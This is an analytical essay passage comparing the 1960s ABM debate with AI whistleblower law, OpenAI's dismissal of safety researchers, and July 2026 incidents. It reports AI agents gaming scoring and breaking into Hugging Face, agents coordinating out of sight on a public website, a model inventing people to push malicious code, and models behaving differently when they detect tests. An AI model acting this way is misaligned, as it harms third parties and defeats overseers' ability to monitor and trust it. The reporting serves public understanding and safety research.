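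The same month, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another researcher OpenAI had dismissed, gave his own account of why. He said the company objected to a document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* discusses his account alongside the letter. OpenAI's dismissals two years later were also over what employees may tell people outside the company.

### Whistleblower law since 2025

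Whistleblower protection forbids employers from punishing people for reporting specified dangers or offenses. In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a California law on the most powerful AI models that extends this protection to some employees of AI companies. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties. As of January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI.

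SB 53 added to an older California law that protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or other violation. The table compares both laws with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025.

| | SB 53's rule for safety staff | California's general rule | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | All employees, but not contractors | AI employees, and contractors in the 2026 version |
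| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of any law, including SB 53 | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of law |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate | A government agency, a superior, a colleague who can investigate, or a public body holding an inquiry | People inside the company and authorities outside it |
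| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force | Still a proposal in August 2026 |

It is not clear who counts as safety staff. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because the definition of a critical safety incident in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* extends to some thefts of a model and to models that deceive their developer. A narrow reading might include only the people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Employees may not know which reading is right until a court decides, perhaps in their own case.

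A "catastrophic risk" must also threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. LawAI points out that an employee who foresaw 49 deaths would not meet the threshold. Few researchers can estimate harms from a new technology that precisely, so some may decide to say nothing.

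SB 53 is more useful to someone who catches a company making a false statement. It forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, so any employee who reports one to the authorities is reporting a violation. Drell and Goldberger corrected Foster's account of their advice in letters to a senator, who invited them to testify. An AI employee now has legal protection for making a comparable correction to the attorney general. But LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress, and SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. California's general rule protects employees who give information to a public body conducting a hearing, but only if they are reporting a violation of law. Someone who wants to warn about a danger that breaks no law has the least protection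 in a magazine or a congressional hearing, where Bethe and York were most effective.

SB 53 doesn't protect people who work for outside evaluators either. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection, according to the California Legislature's analysis. AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behavior, so the change left out some of the people most likely to find a problem.

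SB 53 gives the employees it covers fairly strong protection against retaliation. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can block the punishment while the case continues and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever made a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. But the state can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, so the employee's own lawsuit is the greater threat to the company.

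Shifting the burden of proof matters because employers often give a reason other than retaliation for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. SB 53 might not help her, because even serious harm to children from a consumer product might not meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

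Grassley's bill would fill several of these gaps. It would protect an employee who reported a serious danger that broke no law, without requiring a threat to 50 people, and it would stop companies from requiring employees to agree in advance to settle disputes in private arbitration. A federal law already uses this test to protect government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger", but it does not apply to private companies. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. In August they still saw three significant gaps in the federal proposals, and they wanted Congress to deal with them before a disaster, rather than after one as it had with whistleblower laws for finance.

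### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety, around the start of October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent audit of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Neither side disputes these facts.

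They disagree about the reason for the firings. OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On October 9 it wrote that "a thorough investigation" had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini but did not disclose the specific reasons or connect the firings to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

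The three gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak said that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, and that it objected to how he had dealt with METR. He answered that "talking to METR was my job". Wang, a program manager, said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and that the IT department had not removed the access when she no longer needed it, although she had asked. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow what a model is doing and why. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

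In a joint letter on October 8, the fired researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The Information, a technology news site, had published concerns about monitoring OpenAI's new Astra model on September 1, and the researchers denied giving it those concerns. They also warned that the way they were dismissed was making colleagues afraid to speak. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, also reported their fear of a "chilling" effect.

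These accounts do not strictly contradict each other. Korbak could have been doing his job and still have told METR something the company's rules forbade him to share. OpenAI could have applied a real rule more harshly to people whose work was inconvenient. An outsider would need to see the policies, the messages and the investigation's findings to decide between these possibilities, but OpenAI has published none of the specifics. Outsiders therefore cannot check OpenAI's statement that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns, or Balesni's belief that they had everything to do with them.

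Companies have reason to control what evaluators receive. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A company that gives evaluators details of an unreleased model depends on their security as well as its own. That risk is a reason to give staff clear written rules about what they can share. If Korbak's account is accurate, an employee instead learned the limits from a spoken dismissal, which the risk does little to justify.

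SB 53 might not protect someone in Korbak's position, because METR is not a government authority and telling an evaluator about a danger is not one of the disclosures the law lists. He would have a better claim if he had raised the same danger with a superior and could show that this contributed to his dismissal. An employee who works with an outside evaluator may therefore be safer repeating any serious concern through a protected channel, even though the evaluator probably understands it better than the attorney general's staff would.

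The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see. OpenAI continued the work, signing agreements on November 16 with METR and three other outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. No law required that promise or obliges OpenAI to keep it.

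### What outsiders can demand

An AI company could set up a procedure like the one Bethe used. An employee would submit a draft, and a reviewer would have to answer by a deadline and could remove only trade secrets or details that created a security risk. Without such limits, the company can block a text because it is bad for business. The government's procedure could also be abused, as Colonel Wray's answer in Chicago suggests, but officials had to give a security reason, and the physicists could show that it was a poor one.

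Congress had other ways to get information about the ABM. Its committees decided the Pentagon's budget and could question officials in public, and the administration eventually released a confidential report on Safeguard that Foster had cited to the Senate. Citizens could also sue. *Advice and Dissent* reports that when the White House withheld Garwin's report on the supersonic airliner, the American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of officials of Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club. The Freedom of Information Act, in force since 1967, lets anyone request records from federal agencies and challenge a refusal, but it does not give the public a right to a private company's files.

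Legislators can also question AI companies by letter, but the companies do not have to answer. On September 9, 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked Altman for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. Citing the New York Times, he wrote that OpenAI had set the terms of the Hugging Face audit and had given METR and Redwood, another research group, data from only one week. He asked whether OpenAI had denied the two groups anything and requested answers by September 24. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that, after the dismissals, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify, but it has to decide to use that power against a particular company.

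In California, SB 53's reporting rules come closest to giving outsiders a standing right to company information. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and review them every year. Developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially changed model, and they must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send that office summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Those summaries are confidential because legislators dropped an earlier requirement to publish the assessments, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Outsiders can read what a company chooses to write about its released models, but SB 53 gives them no right to demand the underlying test results.

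Evaluators such as METR can partly make up for this, much as Stern did in Seattle. They see confidential evidence and tell everyone else what they conclude from it. But Stern got his briefing through a senator, and his colleagues had already made their case by then. A company that chooses its evaluators and decides which week of records they can read has much more influence over what they can find.

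Outsiders can sometimes manage without permission, as the Argonne physicists did with Spartan's range. Blumenthal's letter describes researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had apparently used the site for weeks to communicate with one another. The researchers' findings gave a senator specific questions to ask about the limits of the official audit. They could investigate because the posts were public, and could not have done so if the agents had kept their messages on OpenAI's servers.

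## The public argument: checkable engineering claims and open letters

Local opponents of the ABM took much of their technical case from an article Garwin and Bethe published in *Scientific American* in March 1968, after the Defense Department cleared its facts. A reader who knew some physics could check each step of the argument, whatever they thought of the two men. AI researchers have more often addressed the public through short statements signed by many famous people. Since July 2026 they have also been able to cite things that AI models did to real companies and people.

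### Garwin and Bethe's argument

Garwin and Bethe asked what an attacker who knew about the interceptors would do. They did not claim that the interceptors were poor machines. A year later, according to Time's *The ABM*, Bethe called the components "well designed" and accepted the idea of using Sprints to protect Minuteman bases.

They began with the fact that Spartan worked in space, where no air slows a light object. If a missile releases a metal-coated balloon and a heavy warhead at the same speed, both follow the same path for thousands of miles. Radar detects only the waves an object reflects, so a suitable balloon can pass for a warhead. An attacker could also surround the warhead with chaff, or break up the spent rocket so that its fragments flew along with the warhead. Weapons designers call such devices penetration aids. Many weigh little, so one missile can carry a lot of them.

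Sprint partly avoided the problem by waiting for the atmosphere to slow the balloons. But by then a warhead is seconds from its target, and Sprint could defend only a small area around its base. Sentinel had to cover the whole country from a modest number of sites, so it depended on Spartan.

Even without decoys, an attacker could send more warheads than the defense could handle. Each radar could track only a limited number of objects, and each site had a fixed stock of interceptors. The defender had to divide its interceptors among all the places the enemy might strike, while the attacker could aim most of its missiles at one of them.

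Nuclear explosions could also blind the radars. An explosion knocks electrons loose from air molecules, and the free electrons absorb and bend radar waves. Low-frequency radars, which the system used to find warheads at long range, are affected most. An attacker could deliberately set off an early warhead high up to cause this, and the defender's own nuclear interceptors could have the same effect. A warhead travels about four miles a second, so a radar blacked out for 30 seconds misses about 120 miles of its path. Blackout was probably not the cheapest method of attack, though. American analysts studying how to get through a Soviet defense expected it to cost nearly as much as exhausting the interceptors.

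The attacker could also aim at the radars. They were large buildings, much easier to damage than a missile in an underground silo, and the interceptors were useless without them.

Garwin and Bethe then turned from engineering to how governments would behave. They expected a light system costing about $5 billion to encourage a false belief that defense was possible, which would lead to demands for a heavy system costing $40 billion or more. The arms-race argument held even if nobody knew how well the system worked. Soviet planners would add missiles because it might succeed, and American planners could not safely give up any of their own because it might fail. China could design its first missiles with the defense in mind, and Time quoted Bethe as expecting Chinese deployment to be "determined by our ABM system".

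The Pentagon's own experts had reached the main technical conclusion years earlier. DDRE (1961), an assessment from the office of the director of defense research and engineering, called the prospect of effectively defending American cities against a mass Soviet attack "bleak". The office was confident that Nike-Zeus could destroy warheads that arrived a few at a time, but penetration aids would let the enemy ensure America's destruction "at a cheaper cost to himself" than the United States would pay to counter them. A Defense Science Board (1966) task force put blackout first on its list of technical problems. Readers of *Scientific American* did not have these documents, which show that experts with access to classified information saw the same difficulties.

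### Twenty warheads against a hundred interceptors

The decoy argument needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a defender has 100 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, and an enemy sends 20 warheads without decoys. The defender can fire five interceptors at each warhead. The chance that all five miss is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, so the defender will almost certainly stop the whole attack.

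Now the enemy adds nine decoys for each warhead, and the defender cannot tell them apart. There are 200 objects and still only 100 interceptors, so the defender can fire at only half the objects, once each. On average, ten warheads are never fired at and two of the other ten survive, so twelve get through.

| Case | Objects the defender must treat as warheads | Interceptors fired at each | Warheads expected to get through |
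|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 20 | 5 | Fewer than 0.01 |
| Nine identical-looking decoys per warhead | 200 | 1 at half of them, none at the rest | 12 |
| The same decoys, but interceptors that never miss | 200 | 1 at half of them, none at the rest | 10 |
| The same decoys, but radar that correctly rejects 90 percent of them | 38 | 2 or 3 | About 0.4 |

Perfect interceptors would stop only two more warheads, while a radar that could recognize most of the decoys would nearly restore the defense. The dispute therefore depended much less on how good the missiles were than on whether the defender could pick out the warheads. The defender could buy more interceptors, but it would need 1,000 to fire five at every object, and the enemy could respond by releasing more balloons.

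The example leaves things out, some of which help the defender. A Spartan explosion in space could destroy several objects at once if they were close together, so the enemy would have to spread them out. But the near-perfect result without decoys assumes that the five shots fail independently. If there is even a 5 percent chance that blackout or a computer fault disables the whole system, the average number of warheads that get through rises from almost zero to one.

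Any physicist could make these changes because the important premises were public. A light object and a heavy one fall together in a vacuum. The true reliability figure was secret, but a skeptical reader could try 60 percent or 95 percent and reach the same conclusion. Anyone who disagreed with the argument could say which step failed. To refute it, the government had to explain how its radar would recognize decoys, and an appeal to secret knowledge was a weak answer to such a specific question. Newell Mack's colleagues at the University of Washington wrote their own reports on different aspects of the ABM, and their congressman, Brock Adams, put them into the *Congressional Record*, according to *Stopping Sentinel*.

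### Wohlstetter's challenge

Other calculations by the opponents were easier to attack. After Nixon made protecting Minuteman missiles the system's main purpose, the argument turned to how many would survive a Soviet surprise attack in the mid-1970s. George Rathjens, an MIT professor who had worked at the Pentagon, estimated that about a quarter would. Wohlstetter's estimate was about 5 percent. They disagreed about how much blast a silo could withstand, what warheads the Soviets would have, and whether the Soviets could quickly fire replacements for missiles that failed.

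Wohlstetter thought the opponents had been careless enough to violate professional standards. He asked the Operations Research Society of America, the society for specialists in this kind of analysis, to investigate. Its 1971 report largely supported his complaint, finding that leading opponents had used misleading or wrong analyses. Five of the society's twelve council members objected to the report.

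The critics replied that the society had examined a side issue. The disputed estimates were that either 250 or 50 of 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive, and the United States would also have had bombers and submarines. They had also argued that a Soviet force big enough to destroy nearly all of Minuteman could grow a little more and overwhelm Safeguard. If so, a larger threat to Minuteman did not by itself justify Safeguard. That is a good answer on the policy, but it does not excuse a wrong number. Wohlstetter could look for errors only because his opponents had shown their calculations.

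Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, criticized the ABM's opponents in a 1969 article in *Commentary*. He thought the dispute was mainly political and that a wider discontent with the military lay behind the technical objections. He may have been right about many of the campaigners, but their views on the Vietnam War had no bearing on whether their claims about the path of a balloon were correct. Supporters of the ABM also argued that a defense could not be both useless and threatening enough to start an arms race. It could be both, because each side plans for the worst, and the side building the defense has to plan for it to fail while the other side has to plan for it to work.

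### Three public statements about AI

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from advanced technology, published its pause letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. No leading company announced a pause, and Musk founded his own AI company that year. But in April, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law cited the letter when they called for a world summit on AI.

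Outsiders would have struggled to check whether a company had complied with the letter. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or how much computing power went into it, so nobody else could say with confidence what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Some researchers whose work the letter cited also objected that it emphasized hypothetical future systems over harm AI was already doing.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no specific demands, which helps explain how Hinton and Bengio could sign it together with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September. Britain announced an AI summit about a week after the statement,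 and in November it set up what is now the AI Security Institute. But the prime minister had already met the heads of the three companies before the statement appeared, so it is hard to say how much the statement contributed to the summit or the institute.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute returned to a concrete demand with a statement calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, and more than 100,000 people eventually added their names. The heads of the three companies, who had signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one. Eleven months later Coxon was still describing two of those companies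 as racing toward superintelligence.

A short statement can unite people who agree on little else. Bannon and Rice would probably not have signed ten pages on how to regulate AI, and a politician who sees both names on a list learns that the worry is not confined to one party or a few eccentrics. The extinction statement made it much harder to dismiss the risk as science fiction. But readers can check only who signed, which is evidence of what informed people believe. The statement gives no reasoning that a doubter could test, so a doubter can only respond by citing other experts. Signatories can also agree with the sentence for incompatible reasons. Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe at more than 10 percent, but readers could not recalculate that number as they could the decoy example.

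The ABM's opponents also issued collective statements. When the Federation of American Scientists came out against Nixon's plan in March 1969, its newsletter printed the statement with a short background paper on using ABMs to protect the retaliatory force. Organizers of AI statements could likewise publish the evidence in a separate document, without asking every signatory to endorse it.

### Two incidents in July 2026

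AI advocates had much less to put in such a paper in 2023 than they do now. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when some of them broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks with no legitimate solution, and they were looking for ways to fool the automatic scoring. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside the task and unethical.

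The public has evidence of the break-in from the victim, Hugging Face, as well as from OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, five days before OpenAI's own announcement, reports that the company replaced the affected credentials and notified law enforcement. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that at least a week passed between the first misbehavior and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible.

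The details are harder to verify. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They could not question the unreleased model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents. There was far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5 percent, and wrote that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

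The investigators were candid about these limits, which makes their account easier to trust. But nobody outside OpenAI can redo the work without the transcripts. A physicist who doubted Garwin and Bethe could check their claims by hand, whereas someone who doubts that there were 700 attackers has to trust the investigators or persuade OpenAI to give more people access.

The other incident came to light on July 28, when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. It had tested seven models in 122 runs of a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of those runs took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get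 malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. Human reviewers caught and rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 had gone out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic thus agreed with a government examiner about what its model had done. The ABM's critics had no such help from the Pentagon, which spent years disputing their account of its system.

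AISI also ran something closer to a repeatable experiment. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so one possible excuse for the attack was that it thought the maintainer was fictional. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by restarting the task from just before the attack, this time with every outside response simulated. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Starting from the same edited summary, they asked the model direct questions in some runs and let it resume the task in others. After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm someone real and was out of bounds. When it resumed the task, however, it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the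 researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people when questioned separately. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was fictional. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants.

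This is the best equivalent AI advocates have to the decoy calculation. Järviniemi and colleagues report what they changed, how often the models attacked and how they answered the direct questions. Another laboratory could run the same test and get a different number. But it would need the companies' permission, because the researchers read the models' full reasoning and turned off the usual filters against hacking, which ordinary customers can't do.

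### Whether newer models are safer

Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never attacked in that comparison. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why such improvements occurred. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that newer models behave well because they recognize a test.

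*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's own figures on how often its models treat a situation as a test and let that shape what they do. This happened in 32 percent of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic, cheema complains, offers little estimate of how much this changes the results. A test has limited value if the model behaves differently once it notices it is being tested. AISI had a related problem with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which recognized a replayed incident as a simulation so often that the researchers left its results out.

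Not all the evidence points toward improvement, either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a separate test, run before the model's release, in which Astra misbehaved more often than two earlier OpenAI models. It would be wrong for an advocate to say that every new model is more dangerous than the last, or for a company to say that the problem is going away by itself.

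### From the incidents to extinction

A skeptic can accept every number in these reports and still reject the conclusions of the open letters. The models were breaking into systems as their testers had asked. AISI had switched off the companies' filters, left internet access on and not told the models to avoid it. Some of its challenges wrongly ruled out the route to the solution, and many of OpenAI's had no legitimate solution. Most of the techniques were already familiar to security specialists. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends old remedies for the Hugging Face attack, such as isolating untrusted code and limiting what each credential can do, and describes only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new. In its first reply to AISI's report, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during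 testing* (2026), Anthropic said it showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate such agents safely.

The incidents also seem rare. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Anthropic found four incidents, all of which it already knew about, and nothing else as serious.

The skeptic's best point is that the agents were trying to get a passing score, and no one has shown that they wanted power or meant to escape human control. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls this "genie behavior", like a wish granted in a way nobody wanted. Predicting human extinction from such behavior requires assuming that future models will be far more capable, that they will pursue harmful aims persistently and that people will fail to stop them. The July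 incidents provide a little evidence about the second assumption and almost none about the others.

Some of these objections are weaker than they look. AISI says that flawed instructions do not fully explain the behavior, because in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. Some of the consequences were also real. Hugging Face was broken into, and Forkast reports that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, 15 real systems downloaded a malicious package that Mythos 5 had published. The unusual test conditions are less reassuring inside a frontier AI company, which may run its newest models with fewer safeguards than its customers get. And a scan can miss misconduct when the model's faulty reasoning makes its actions look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged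 Mythos 5 in the company's own incident.

None of this turns a forecast into an observation. Garwin and Bethe also mixed the two, and their prediction of an arms race was harder to check than their account of decoys. But they could have left the prediction out, because the country had little reason to buy a system that would not work. AI advocates, by contrast, are warning about a technology that works well enough for its agents to break into a company. The July evidence supports narrower demands than a ban on superintelligence: limits on internet access during tests, monitoring that can stop an agent while it is acting, and investigators whose access does not depend on the company. AISI has already adopted the first two for its own tests. Anyone who wants a ban has to defend the forecast separately and say what would change their mind about it.

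At least one legislator has used the incidents to argue for a specific law. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said on August 6, two days after AISI published its report, that the findings made passing the AI Kill Switch Act more urgent, according to Forkast. Lieu was already sponsoring the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, so the report strengthened his argument but did not change his position.

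## Testimony before legislatures

In September 1967, McNamara named seven scientists who had advised against a heavy missile defense but did not mention that six of them also opposed the light one he was announcing. Congress could have called them to testify about what they had told Johnson. But the Senate Armed Services Committee usually heard only the administration's side on weapons, and it called no opponents of the ABM to its 1968 hearings.

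J. William Fulbright, the Arkansas Democrat who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, arranged his own hearings on missile defense. His committee did not write the defense bill, but it dealt with arms control and the Soviet Union, and a missile defense affected both. He set up a special subcommittee on disarmament under Albert Gore of Tennessee, father of the later vice president. Congressional critics of the ABM got much of their technical case from the hearings Gore held in 1969 and 1970.

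The first hearings took place in March 1969, before Nixon had announced what he would do. Bethe, Killian, Kistiakowsky and York testified against the system Johnson had ordered. All but Bethe were on McNamara's list of seven, so senators could now hear from them directly. The witnesses argued that even Chinese missiles could easily get through and that deployment might start a new arms race. As the hearings went on, they focused increasingly on the technical objection. Many opponents hoped it would persuade members of Congress who cared little about arms control, since even a senator who wanted to outbuild the Soviet Union had no reason to buy a defense that would fail.

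### Laird's list

A week after Nixon announced Safeguard, Laird defended it before the subcommittee. When he said it would not set off a new arms race, Fulbright interrupted to say that nearly every witness from outside the Pentagon thought the system was not much good. Laird told him to listen to other scientists too. Fulbright asked for names, excluding contractors and people on the Pentagon's payroll, and Laird promised a list.

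Gore invited four of the eight people on the list to testify. Detlev Bronk, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, asked to be excused because his opinions "would be dangerously unqualified". Teller, Wigner and MacDonald testified in May. All three supported deployment, but none tried to rebut the opponents' technical objections.

The administration could list Teller, Wigner and MacDonald as supporters of Safeguard, but once they had to explain their positions, it was clear that each supported a different system from the one in the bill. Teller and Wigner valued Safeguard as a step toward a heavy defense of the population against the Soviet Union. Nixon had expressly rejected such a defense because he thought the United States could not win the arms race that would follow. MacDonald would accept a very limited deployment if the government also committed to developing a better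 system for the missile bases, which he thought it could do quickly.

### A chance meeting at an airport

David Packard, Laird's deputy, had run the two-month review that produced Safeguard. On March 26, 1969, Fulbright asked him who had taken part. Packard said he had used the Pentagon's staff and its usual scientific evaluators, and had also talked to some scientists with no connection to the department. When Fulbright asked who they were, Packard named Wolfgang Panofsky, for whom he had "a very high regard", and could not remember any others.

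Panofsky directed the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, a physics laboratory in California. He had chaired PSAC's panel on strategic weapons and still advised the government on the subject. He is not known to have given his opinion of the ABM in public before. Two days after Packard's testimony, he appeared before the subcommittee and said he had not advised any branch of the government on the Safeguard decision. Gore asked how long he and Packard had talked, and Panofsky said about half an hour. When Gore asked which of them had called on the other, Panofsky answered, "We happened to accidentally meet at the airport." He then explained at length why he considered Safeguard "an unwise decision from many points of view", including engineering and cost.

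Packard had also promised Fulbright a written list of the outside scientists he had consulted. The list instead named people whom Foster, the Pentagon's research director, had consulted, including every member of PSAC and the Defense Science Board. Fulbright asked in writing when these consultations had happened. Packard's answers, sent in April, showed that neither body had taken part in the review.

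Fulbright needed no knowledge of physics to ask an official whom he had consulted, when and for how long. Someone then checked the answers with the people named. The official might have been able to argue for hours about radar, but he had no good answer to Panofsky's account of their meeting at the airport.

### The O'Neill report

In 1970 the administration asked for money for more Safeguard sites, and Gore held hearings again. Kistiakowsky, Wiesner, Hornig, York and Panofsky were among the witnesses who opposed the expansion. When Foster testified on June 4, Fulbright reminded him that every former presidential science adviser was against it. Fulbright also listed recent weapons that had cost billions more than the Pentagon had told Congress, or had worked so badly that they might be unusable. He said he did not see how Foster could be so confident given this record.

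Foster replied that he had put together a committee of scientists to review the program and had deliberately included opponents, who, as he recalled, outnumbered the supporters. He had told the members to put politics aside and consider only whether the deployment would do what the Pentagon wanted. According to Foster, they reported that "this equipment will do the job". He was suggesting that the senators' witnesses had let politics affect their technical judgment, and that similar scientists approved of Safeguard when they had to consider only the engineering.

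The senators asked who was on the committee and whether they could read its report, which was confidential. Foster could not recall every name, but he mentioned Marvin Goldberger and Sidney Drell, who had each chaired PSAC's strategic weapons panel after Panofsky. Within about a week, both men wrote to Gore to deny that the committee had taken the position Foster described, and Gore invited them to testify.

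On June 29 Goldberger called Safeguard "spherically senseless", meaning that it made no sense from any direction. He argued that it would make no difference if the Soviet Union had enough accurate missiles to threaten the Minuteman force, and that the Chinese could get around it entirely by attacking cities from ships or aircraft. Drell added that the system was not worth its cost. When Senator Clifford Case asked Drell whether he opposed it because he thought little of the Soviets' abilities, Drell said no, he had "merely a contempt for the capability of Safeguard".

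After that the Pentagon had little reason to keep the report secret, and released it on July 24. The committee's chairman was Lawrence O'Neill, the president of a research institute that worked on the ABM under contract, so the administration could hardly say that its enemies had written it. The report compared Safeguard with the three purposes Nixon had given it:

| Nixon's purpose for Safeguard | What the O'Neill committee reported |
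|---|---|
| Protecting Minuteman missiles from a Soviet surprise attack | The Pentagon could devise a more cost-effective defense of the bases than the proposed expansion |
| Protecting the population from a Chinese attack | The members did not agree |
| Stopping an accidental launch | Hardly any discussion, because the purpose was so vague |

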